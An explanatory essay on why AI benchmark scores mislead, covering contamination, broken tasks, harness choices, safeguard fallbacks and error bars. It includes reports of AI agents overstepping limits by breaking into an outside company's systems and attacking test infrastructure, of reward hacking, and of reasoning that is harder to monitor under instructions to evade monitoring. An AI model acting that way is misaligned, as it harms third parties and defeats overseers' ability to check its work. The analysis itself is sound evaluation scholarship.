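When a person or an AI model grades the answers, readers need to know how far two graders would agree. The raw agreement rate can mislead, because two graders who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time by luck (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Statisticians use measures that subtract the agreement expected by chance. If these two graders agree on 85% of answers, their agreement is only a sixth of the way from chance to perfect. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no such measure. He picked the papers to illustrate various failings, so the share in the whole field may be lower.

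The human grades that developers use to check AI graders may be no better documented. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) examined how papers on language processing describe their human evaluations and concluded that poorly documented or inconsistent evaluations can't serve as a reliable standard for AI graders.

### SWE-bench Verified and its retirement

The best-documented case of these faults is SWE-bench Verified. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses problems that users had reported in 12 open-source Python projects and grades solutions with the original programmers' tests, as SWE-bench Pro does. Some of those tests required details missing from the problem report, and some could fail at random because of the computer's setup. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, three to a task, and kept 500. It released them in August 2024 with *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*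 (2024), and most large developers began using the new set in their release announcements.

By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the slowdown came from the models or the tasks, OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. OpenAI reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a sound solution that uses a different name fails. Another task came from a code change that fixed three problems, and its tests cover all three although its description covers only one.

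The 59.4% applies only to the tasks the engineers audited. It comes to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that failed all 82 could still score up to 84%, which was not far above the record at the time. The audit also couldn't reveal much about tests that are too lenient, because those would mostly be among the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently, which the engineers didn't review.

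OpenAI's second finding was contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. Developers train models on huge amounts of public text and code, including the projects behind SWE-bench, their fixes and related discussion. OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter that the task description did not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

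OpenAI then tested for memorization directly. It gave GPT-5 the details of every task and had it question three other models for up to 15 turns, trying different ways to draw out memorized material. One AI judge rated the answers, and a second checked strong cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given the solution away. All three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the exact fix or the wording of the description for some tasks. Google's model did so from a task's identification number alone.

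OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and wrote that further gains no longer reflected "meaningful improvements in models' real-world software development abilities", a stronger claim than its evidence supports. The probes show that models had memorized some tasks, but not how many points this added to their scores. METR's maintainers also accepted more work from newer models on the same benchmark, although acceptance rose more slowly than the pass rate. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that OpenAI might also have had a strategic interest, since a contaminated test can inflate its rivals' scores, though OpenAI had found the same problem in its own model.

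OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it had found fewer and milder cases of memorization. It withdrew the recommendation five months later, after an audit produced the estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken. In that audit, an automated review with a final human check flagged 200 of the 731 tasks as broken, and a separate panel of engineers flagged 249.

With so many broken tasks, the top score should have been lower than it was. The best model OpenAI mentions passed 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, it passed at least 105. Some broken tasks have tests so lenient that incomplete work passes, but the two reviews put only about 30 and 69 tasks in that category. The model probably passed many of the others by guessing or remembering a requirement it hadn't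 been given. Broken tasks raise some scores and lower others, so nobody can correct a published score by adding a fixed amount.

A score on only the valid tasks would be more informative. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants every leaderboard result to include a second score on any cleaner subset, along with audit findings, the hidden requirements in the tests and the results of checks for leaks.

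### What fresh questions show

Probing a model's memory can prove that it has seen a test question, but the model may have learned from the question even if the probe finds nothing. Evaluators can avoid this uncertainty by writing new questions after the model's training has ended. When researchers did this for GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, models scored significantly lower on the new questions, and Bean and colleagues consider contamination the likely reason. However, scores may also drop because the new questions are harder.

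The table with the GPQA scores also includes *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), a collection of 41 security bugs in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. All the bugs were reported in 2024 or later, and V8's developers have since repaired them. The model receives a description of the bug and the repair, and has 300 turns to turn the bug into an attack. There are 16 marks for partial progress, and the highest is for running code of the attacker's choice. OpenAI tested its models on these bugs and then on a new set from the previous three months.

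| | ExploitBench | June–August 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |
| Bugs | 41 | 20 |
| Credit for partial progress | Yes, on the public leaderboard | No |

Sol's score fell partly because of how it was measured. According to Epoch AI, the public leaderboard for ExploitBench shows the average share of the 16 marks earned. If OpenAI's 78.5% is such an average, it includes partial credit for incomplete attacks, which the newer test does not give. Partial credit can make a large difference. In Lee and Brumley's main experiment, the earlier model GPT-5.5 triggered 27 of the 41 bugs but never managed to run its own code. OpenAI also says in a footnote that the 5.5% is an artifact of the 300-turn limit, and that Sol scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits.

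Partial credit can't explain the fall in Astra's score, because a score of 100% should mean that it ran its own code on all 41 bugs. Contamination is one plausible reason, since many of the older bugs had been public for a year or two, along with whatever specialists had written about them. In *Path to Astra* (2026), a safety update from early September, OpenAI gave "contamination concerns" as its reason for building the new set.

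But the new test also seems to be harder. OpenAI warns that some of the 20 bugs may not allow an attacker to run code. If five don't, Astra succeeded on 52% of the rest. The new test includes official releases of Chrome, whereas Lee and Brumley's grader runs V8 on its own. The counting may differ as well. Since 39% of 20 bugs is 7.8, OpenAI must have averaged several runs, while Lee and Brumley's main results count a bug if any of three runs succeeds.

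Memorization is unlikely to fully explain the high scores on the older set. Some of those bugs have no public attack or bug report, as The Decoder noted, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reproduced one that human researchers had failed to crack for more than a year. On the new set, Astra found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities, which it can't have learned from its training data.

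To separate the two explanations, evaluators could compare Astra's attempts on older bugs with and without a public attack, counting turns as well as successes because it eventually solved them all. They could also give both the older and newer sets to a capable model whose training ended before any of the bugs became public. If that model also did much worse on the newer set, that would show the newer set is harder. Without such a comparison, the drop from 100% to 39% can't be used to measure contamination, but it does show that the perfect score doesn't indicate how often Astra would succeed against a newly reported bug. The 39% is much better evidence of that, though it comes from only 20 bugs and may be too low.

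Using private material is another way to avoid contamination. *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested eight combinations of model and harness on codebases that Specific Labs licensed from companies. The best combination, Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code, solved 38.8%, about half of what Fable 5 scored on SWE-bench Pro. Here too, the tasks may be harder as well as unfamiliar, and there are only ten of them.

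### Passing without doing the task

A grader checks for signs that a task is complete, and a capable model may produce those signs without doing the work. Developers call this reward hacking. It differs from an accidental pass because the model's own actions defeat the check. More capable models may be better at it, so a benchmark can become less trustworthy as models improve, even if its questions stay the same.

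Lee and Brumley designed their grader to prevent cheating. It runs each attack on a clean copy of the software that the model can't alter, and it requires values that change with every run, so a model can't pass by repeating an answer it has seen. They also searched the records of all runs for signs of cheating and read some of the records by hand.

In 2026, agents working on *ExploitGym* (2026), a similar benchmark with 898 tasks, broke into an outside company's systems. OpenAI later built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests, according to OpenAI's safety update (the launch announcement gives 48%). Astra never attempted one, and it still solved some tasks legitimately.

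These percentages come from tests that OpenAI designed to tempt the models, so they don't indicate how many passes on ordinary benchmarks are false. Finding that out requires examining the runs. Evaluators often rely on the model's written reasoning for this, but OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's in tests where the models were told to evade monitoring. A developer that reports a high score on an agent benchmark should say whether anyone checked the successful runs for shortcuts, and whether any shortcuts found were counted as failures.

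### Comparisons with people

Companies often compare a model's score with a human one, because "above expert level" means more to most readers than a percentage. The human score depends on who takes the test and under what conditions. A specialist may do badly on questions from a neighboring field, and someone with a search engine and several hours will do better than someone with no search engine and little time. Participants paid a fixed amount per answer also have a reason to hurry, which lowers the human score used for the comparison.

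Benchmark papers rarely describe these conditions. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks that combine images and text. Of these, 49 had a human baseline and 47 gave a score for it, but only one stated how much time people had. Only one gave the resolution of their screens, which matters when a question is about a small detail in a picture. Among the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 32% included a comparison with people.

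*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, says developers should report how many people took the human test, their qualifications, how they were recruited, how much time they had and what resources they could use. Developers should also report any important difference between the human test and the model's. The same details should accompany a statement that OpenAI quotes in its launch announcement. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation said that Astra beat the foundation's human baseline for efficiency on 96% of the levels of ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games.

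A human baseline can also expose faults in the grading, as it did when the maintainers in METR's study rejected human-written changes that their projects had previously merged. Similarly, if qualified experts score 90% on a multiple-choice test, errors in the answer key may account for some of the missing 10%.

Some comparisons with people lack a human baseline. After reading Mythos Preview's attempts on ExploitBench, Lee said the model worked like a "fairly competent" security researcher, The Decoder reported. This is one expert's impression of the transcripts. Lee is well qualified to judge, as he is credited with more than 20 browser vulnerabilities, but he also helped create the benchmark. A measured comparison would require human researchers to attempt the same 41 bugs with the same information and a comparable limit on their effort.

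## Which system produced the score

Comparisons between models also need equal conditions, which are hard to arrange on agent benchmarks because the model runs inside other software, called a harness. The harness determines, for example, what to drop when the conversation grows too long and whether to restart after a crash. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) therefore treats an agent's score as a property of the whole system. He cites the SWE-agent researchers, who raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 percentage points without changing the model.

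Safety scores also depend on the surrounding software. OpenAI gave its models computer tasks selected to provoke misbehavior. The failure rate was 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.4% for GPT-6 Astra. With Auto-review, a check on the agent's actions built into OpenAI's coding product Codex, the rates were 4.3% and 1.8%, so Astra's advantage shrank from about 20 percentage points to 2.5. Someone building their own agent on one of these models needs the rates without Auto-review, while the rates with it are more useful to a Codex user.

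### What a score on ARC-AGI-3 means

In September 2026, Astra scored 62.7% on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. ARC-AGI-3, made by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. After every action, the model receives the state of the game as text, and it has to find out by trial what its actions do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize tests commercial models on unpublished games. It calls this set "Semi-Private" because the games still pass through the servers of the companies whose models it tests. Another 25 games are public.

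The ARC-AGI-3 score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with the number people needed. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that 100% means completing every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline. A model can therefore lose points on a game it finishes if it takes more actions than people needed. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best model scored 0.51%. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol held the record at 7.8%.

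### Two ways to remember a game

That record looked low to OpenAI, whose model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished the game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low record to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and the accompanying brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so in a long game the model lost its early moves as well.

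OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the reasoning in the conversation, and instead of deleting old messages it used compaction, in which the system summarizes a conversation that has become too long and continues from the summary. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. The gain didn't come from a larger memory, because OpenAI's limit of 175,000 tokens holds about as much text here as the original limit of 175,000 characters. Most of the text is game grids, which OpenAI's software splits into about one token per character.

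ARC Prize now tests models in two ways. The Standard harness gives every model the same bare interface, and each model selects which of its notes to keep for later turns. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features each developer designed for its model. For Astra, these are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize can't read the retained reasoning.

In the Standard harness, a model's success depends heavily on how well it writes notes to itself. Astra invented a shorthand for these notes. In one game, it recorded a planned sequence of changes to two mechanisms as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense.

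This matters for long tasks. An ARC-AGI-3 game can last hundreds of moves, and many of the jobs for which companies advertise their agents can take as many steps. It doesn't matter for a test like GPQA Diamond, where no question requires remembering an earlier one.

### Effort and cost

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score and a total cost, given here to the nearest $100, for six levels of reasoning effort in each harness:

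| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

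The two scores people quote, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels, because each is the best in its column. The harness made a difference of 36 points at maximum effort and more than 80 at low effort, so readers can't convert a Provider Adapter score to a Standard one by subtracting a fixed number of points.

Reasoning effort made a large difference in the Standard harness, where the best and worst scores are 45 points apart, but very little in the Provider Adapter. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best score in the Standard harness. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so small differences, such as that between 98.4% and 99.9%, may be due to chance.

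Oddly, the table shows Astra doing twice as well in the Standard harness with no reasoning as with low reasoning effort. Chance may have contributed here too. Another possible explanation is that a model without private reasoning does its thinking in the visible notes, which the Standard harness keeps.

Higher effort usually made a run cheaper. Every move costs money, and more thinking per move can lower the total by helping the model work out the game and waste fewer moves. The better harness, the Provider Adapter, was also cheaper. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter and finished about 3.7 times faster. "High effort" is therefore a poor guide to what a result cost, and a release document should give the cost separately.

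A spending limit can also change a score. ARC Prize's testing policy sets a maximum of $10,000 per run, yet all twelve Astra runs cost more. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reported that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, had also used more than $10,000 on the 55 Semi-Private games, and announced a hard maximum per game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* counts unfinished tasks as wrong. If the foundation had stopped each run at $10,000, Astra's scores would probably have been much lower in both harnesses.

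A single score also doesn't show how much performance depends on effort. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 includes curves showing results at several effort levels. These help customers who can't afford the highest setting, and they make it harder to unfairly compare one model at full effort with another at half.

### Fewer moves than people

Greg Kamradt's statement that Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels refers to Astra running with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort. On average, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the baseline.

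To set the baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for puzzle experience. For each level, it took the median number of actions among the players who completed it. Because this excludes people who gave up or got stuck, the baseline is more demanding than a typical participant's performance. OpenAI estimated from the game records that the average human tester would have scored 48%, not 100%. In this respect, Kamradt's phrase "human parity" understates the result.

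But the comparison covers only the number of moves. A model can compute between moves for as long as its budget allows without lowering its measured efficiency. ARC Prize paid participants $115 for a 90-minute session, or about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed. If the Semi-Private set still had 55 games, Astra's run at maximum effort in the Provider Adapter cost about $315 per game, roughly 18 to 25 times as much, depending on whether the participant completed the game.

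ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. The people in the baseline had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools and doesn't compare them with the human data. People do remember what they were thinking a moment ago, though, so a harness that preserves the model's reasoning arguably matches their situation better than one that erases it.

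### The row in OpenAI's table

The results table in OpenAI's launch announcement listed ARC-AGI-3 scores of 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter, while the scores for Sol and Opus 5 came from the official harness, which discards reasoning.

OpenAI says in a footnote to Astra's score that it used its own harness, which "changes two settings to better match real-world performance", and that the changes "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3". Both statements are fair, but the footnote doesn't mention that the other models in the row ran without these settings. It also leaves out that the settings can make a very large difference to the score, which OpenAI knew from its own experiment in July.

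The row misled people. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the news site's own launch coverage compared 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the harness. The site now considers 62.7% against 7.8% the proper comparison.

On the day of the launch, Ted Sanders of OpenAI, who had co-written the July article, conceded on the forum Hacker News that the comparison with Sol was not like for like. He explained that OpenAI had no Semi-Private score for Sol with the new settings and guessed that it would be about 30%. That gives three possible comparisons:

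| Comparison | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's table, with different harnesses | 7.8% | 99.9% | 92 points |
| Standard harness for both | 7.8% | 62.7% | 55 points |
| Retained reasoning and compaction for both | About 30% (estimate) | 99.9% | About 70 points |

Sanders's guess is reasonable. In the official harness, Sol scored 5.5 points lower on the Semi-Private games than on the public ones. Subtracting 5.5 points from its 38.3% gives 33%, and reducing it in the same proportion gives 22%. ARC Prize's policy describes the public games as the harder set, which would raise the estimate, but Sol scored higher on them.

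Astra is far ahead of Sol in every row, so the mixed comparison exaggerates a real advance. Such a comparison could mislead readers more when two models are close. Without estimating Sol's score, OpenAI could have given readers an even comparison by printing Astra's 62.7%, which ARC Prize published on the day of the launch, next to the 99.9%.

### Which harness gives the right score

ARC Prize argues for the Standard harness on the grounds that identical conditions make results comparable across companies, and that a truly general intelligence should be able to manage its own notes. The foundation originally kept all custom harnesses off its official leaderboard because it wanted to measure the intelligence of the model, not of the people who had built software for a particular task. The Decoder reported good evidence for this concern from a test with Duke University, in which Claude Opus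 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a handmade harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

Zeng and colleagues showed how much such software can raise a score. In their harness, Schema, the model writes the rules of each game as a program, checks the program's predictions against what happens, and uses the program to plan its moves. With Schema, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together reached about 99% on the public games, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35%. ARC Prize's verified score for Opus 4.8 on the Semi-Private games had been 1.5%. The comparison somewhat overstates Schema's effect, because its developers knew the public games and reran each game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting, keeping the better result. But these advantages can't plausibly account for most of the 97-point gap.

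OpenAI's argument is different, because retained reasoning and compaction are not specific to puzzle games. The company trains its models to work with both, uses both in ChatGPT and Codex, and offers them to any developer. Removing them tests a model in conditions that it wasn't built for and that its users don't have to encounter. The Duke result doesn't undermine this argument, because Astra scored 99.9% on games that ARC Prize had kept private, with settings that OpenAI did not design for those games.

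When OpenAI published its July experiment, François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI series, told The Decoder that different settings for different companies raise "a potential parity issue", but that he could accept them "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". ARC Prize now publishes labeled results for both harnesses.

Both harnesses affect how models compare. The Provider Adapter lets each company use its own memory system, so a better score may reflect a better summarizer. The Standard harness treats all models alike, but it hurts some models' performance more than others', and the foundation has changed it over time. Around the time it tested Opus 4.8, the foundation reworded the prompt to explicitly invite models to carry information forward, so scores from before and after that change don't come from quite the same test.

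Later results show that the choice of harness can decide which model ranks first. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) adds that it did so with the Provider Adapter and scored 70.3% in the Standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%, a drop of about 48 points compared with about 30 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Standard results with 81.2%. In December, OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore both have truthfully claimed the top score on ARC-AGI-3 if they didn't mention the harness.

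The Standard harness has become more useful for tracking progress, because scores with the Provider Adapter have almost no room left to rise. Between Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the score rose by 0.1 points with the Provider Adapter and by 7.6 points with the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter score is the better guide for developers who intend to use OpenAI's memory features, while the Standard score is better for those whose software must work with models from several companies and so keeps only plain text between turns.

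A score can also be a poor measure of what a model could do with better software. TNW reports that Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia. This may not amount to a score of 100%, since the model may not have cleared the levels efficiently, but it does show that 30.2% was not the limit of the model's ability.

### Scores from a version the public can't use

A company may test one version of a model and sell another, often for good reason. OpenAI got Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, the collection of browser bugs, by running the model without the public product's safeguards. This was the right way to find out how dangerous the model could be, but the version OpenAI released refuses to write even a demonstration attack. The claim that Astra can turn known browser bugs into working attacks is therefore fair only if it refers to the underlying model, not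 to what an ordinary customer can get the released version to do.

The same announcement contains several smaller gaps of this kind, most of them in footnotes. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding things on a computer screen, and on ExploitGym, the scores listed under "Fable" are from the less restricted Mythos. OpenAI tested its models in its research environment or through its programming interface, and warns that answers in ChatGPT may differ slightly because ChatGPT uses different prompts and tools. It also says that the Sol in ChatGPT's chat mode is a slightly different version from the one it tested.

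A model can change while its name stays the same. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI says that its scores for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those in earlier cards. The difference between a new model's score and an old model's published score could therefore reflect changes in both models.

Outside evaluators face the same problem and depend on the developer to solve it. METR (2026) states that OpenAI gave it the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version, presumably without the usual safeguards, and a guide to setting up the Codex harness. METR also discloses that its report needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff. Readers can tell from these details which system METR evaluated and how independent the evaluation was.

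### When two models share a score

In June 2026, the released Claude Fable 5 system consisted of two models, because it could fall back to Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, describes how this confused professional testers. In Anthropic's own applications, the switch happened automatically. The Claude Code harness recorded it in a separate log rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model had answered. Through the programming interface, the model refused instead, and the tester could either send the question to Opus 4.8 or mark it as a failure.

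Vals AI, a company that tests models, published two sets of results. On GPQA Diamond, the system ranked second with the fallback (93.18%) and 94th when refusals were counted as failures (55.56%).

Together, the two scores set a lower bound on Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered, which neither score measures alone. The 37.6-point difference between them comes from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then got right. Fable 5 therefore refused at least 37.6% of the test and answered at most 62.4%. Since it answered 55.56% of all the questions correctly, its accuracy on those it attempted was at least 55.56 / 62.4, or about 89%. Fable 5 did well on the science questions its safeguards let it answer, but this doesn't show how it would have done on the rest, because the safeguards targeted particular subjects. Vals AI saw it refuse nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity.

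Counting refusals as failures lowered Vals AI's overall index, an average over many tests, only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so the index barely reflected the problem. A software company could ignore the difference, but a biology laboratory would have found the model nearly useless for its main purpose.

Artificial Analysis, which compares models on a mixture of ten tests, reported a single score for the whole system and noted that about 8% of the tasks had fallen back to Opus 4.8. Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for AI agents, reported the fallback tasks separately. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and the system passed 17.6% of those in which Opus 4.8 took over. The combined rate was 22.0%, behind GPT-5.5 at 24.0%. Separate results are the most informative, but the two groups contain different tasks, so the gap between 22.8% and 17.6% doesn't measure how much weaker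 Opus 4.8 is.

ARC Prize declined to test Fable 5 because Anthropic required every user to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days. ARC Prize sends its unpublished games only to companies that agree to keep nothing. A score can therefore be missing from a comparison table for reasons unrelated to the model's ability.

*The Batch* points out that testing without the safeguards would not solve the problem, because the public can't use that version. It also notes that Anthropic can change the safeguards at any time. A score measured with the fallback on therefore needs to be reported with the date of the test.

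### The Llama 4 leaderboard entry

An earlier dispute involved Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta announced in April 2025. Meta advertised the model's high position on LMArena, a public leaderboard that shows users two anonymous answers to their question and ranks models by the users' votes. The entry that earned this position was an experimental version that Meta had optimized for conversation, not the version that anyone could download.

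Meta did describe the entry as an experimental chat version in its announcement. Like OpenAI's footnote, the disclosure was accurate, but readers could easily miss that the ranking did not apply to the model they were about to install. The two versions could rank very differently because people vote partly on style, which a developer can change without making the model more capable. According to TNW, critics accused Meta of publishing results from an internal version, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time of the release, later said the company had fudged the results.

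Only a test of the downloadable model could have supported a claim about it. Adding the word "experimental" to the claim would not have been enough. Likewise, a score from either the safeguarded or the unrestricted version of a product supports claims only about the version tested, unless the developer shows that the safeguards make no difference on that test.

### The system facts a claim needs

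Someone who makes a capability claim should state the following facts about the system, for each model in a comparison:

- **Version:** the exact model or snapshot, the date of the test, and whether customers can use that version.
- **Harness:** its name and version, the prompt, and what it keeps or deletes between turns. OpenAI sets a good example in a footnote on the coding test FrontierCode, where it prints the extra instructions it gave Astra.
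- **Tools:** whether the model could search the web, run code or use other software, and whether people in a human comparison could do the same.
- **Reasoning effort:** the level that produced this particular score, and ideally the scores at other levels.
- **Budget:** the limits on turns, tokens, time and money, what happened when an attempt reached one, and the actual cost.
- **Safeguards:** whether they were on, how many items the model refused or passed to another model, which model answered those, and how the tester counted them.
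- **Tester:** who ran the test, and what access and setup help the developer provided.

A short announcement has no room for all of this and can link to most of it, but facts that would change the reader's conclusion belong beside the score. These are the harness for Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score and the fallback for Fable 5's GPQA score.

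## Sampling error and the choice of the best run

Two runs of the same model, in the same harness and at the same effort, rarely give the same score. A different set of equally good questions would change the score too. Statistics can show how large these chance differences are likely to be, and therefore whether chance could explain a lead of two or three points. When a company publishes the highest of several scores, the published score is also biased upward.

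### The error in one score

Suppose a model would solve a share p of all possible items of some kind, and a benchmark contains n of them, drawn at random. Each item scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The variance of one item, meaning its average squared distance from p, is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The variances of independent items add up, so the number of right answers has a variance of np(1 − p). Dividing that number by n to get the score divides the variance by n². The standard error is the square root of what remains:

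SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 74% on 500 items has a standard error of just under 2 percentage points. About 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so the usual 95% confidence interval is 74% ± 3.8 points. Halving that margin would take four times as many items.

Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting the number of questions and the standard error with every score. Its formulas treat the questions as a random sample from an imaginary larger population. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which summarizes a 2026 report by the American standards agency, explains that a score can estimate either "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the benchmark's own questions, or "generalized accuracy", which is performance on all questions like them. Capability claims concern generalized accuracy, which has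 the wider margin of error. A benchmark can therefore show a clear difference between two models on its own questions without establishing that they differ on similar questions in general.

### The error in a comparison

If two models each score about 74% on 500 items and their errors are independent, the variances add again. The standard error of the difference is √2 times that of one score, and the 95% margin grows to ±5.4 points. But two models that take the same test tend to find the same items hard. If r is the correlation between their results item by item, then

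SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

With r = 0.6, the margin shrinks to ±3.4 points. At that correlation, the models get different results on only about 77 of the 500 items, compared with about 192 if their results were independent. Items on which the models agree don't affect the lead, so the lead varies less by chance. This paired comparison requires each model's result on every item, because the correlation can't be calculated from the two total scores.

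When only total scores are available, the standard error of a single score can serve as a rough estimate of the standard error of a paired difference. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the two are about equal on most benchmarks, which is what the formula gives for a correlation of 0.5. By this rule, Astra's lead over a rival on GPQA Diamond needs to be about 2.7 points to stand out from chance in a single run. Its leads over GPT-5.6 Sol (1.4 points) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (0.7 points) are both smaller than that.

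Miller shows how easily a table of scores can mislead with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought:

| Benchmark | Questions | Galleon's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | +2.5 | +1.2 to +3.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | −3.1 | −7.2 to +1.0 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in many languages) | 2,500 | −2.7 | −6.1 to +0.7 |

Dreadnought scores higher than Galleon on two of the three tests, and by larger margins than Galleon's lead on MATH. But only Galleon's lead is statistically significant, because the confidence intervals for the other two differences include zero.

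Benchmark designers can use the same arithmetic to work out how many questions they need. Under Miller's assumptions, detecting a true difference of 3 points four times out of five takes about 970 questions. That figure leaves out variation between a model's attempts at the same question. Including it, as Miller does in a later example, would raise the number to roughly 3,900 with a single attempt per question.

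### Related questions and small benchmarks

The formula assumes that items are independent. MGSM breaks this assumption because its 2,500 questions are 250 problems, each in ten languages. A model that solves a problem in French will probably solve it in German, so the ten versions carry less information than ten separate problems. Miller's clustered standard error corrects for this by adding a term for every pair of related questions whose results go up or down together. For Anthropic models, the correction raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM, and from 0.44 to 1.34 on DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages. SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from only 12 projects, so its margin of error may also be wider than the simple formula gives.

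The 95% interval is less reliable for small benchmarks because it depends on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 sets of test results with known accuracies and counted how often the interval contained the true accuracy. It did so only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and even less often with fewer questions.

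The formula fails completely for scores of 0% or 100%. It gives Astra's perfect score on the 41 bugs of ExploitBench a standard error of zero, as if Astra were certain to succeed on any further bug. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, an older formula that avoids this error, or a Bayesian interval, which in its simplest form assumes at the start that every accuracy is equally likely. The Wilson interval for 41 successes out of 41 runs from about 91% to 100%. For Astra's 39% on the 20 newer bugs, it runs from about 21% to 60%, if the score is treated as a single run. The choice of formula hardly matters at 500 items, where for a score of 74% the Wilson interval differs from the one based on the standard error by about 0.2 points at each end.

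### What repeated runs reveal

Imagine two benchmarks with the same number of items, on each of which a model averages 50%. On the first, it always solves half the items and never solves the rest. On the second, it has an even chance of solving each item. The standard error formula gives the same value for both, but repeating the first test would produce the same score every time, while the score on the second would vary from run to run.

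Wang splits the total variance into these two parts:

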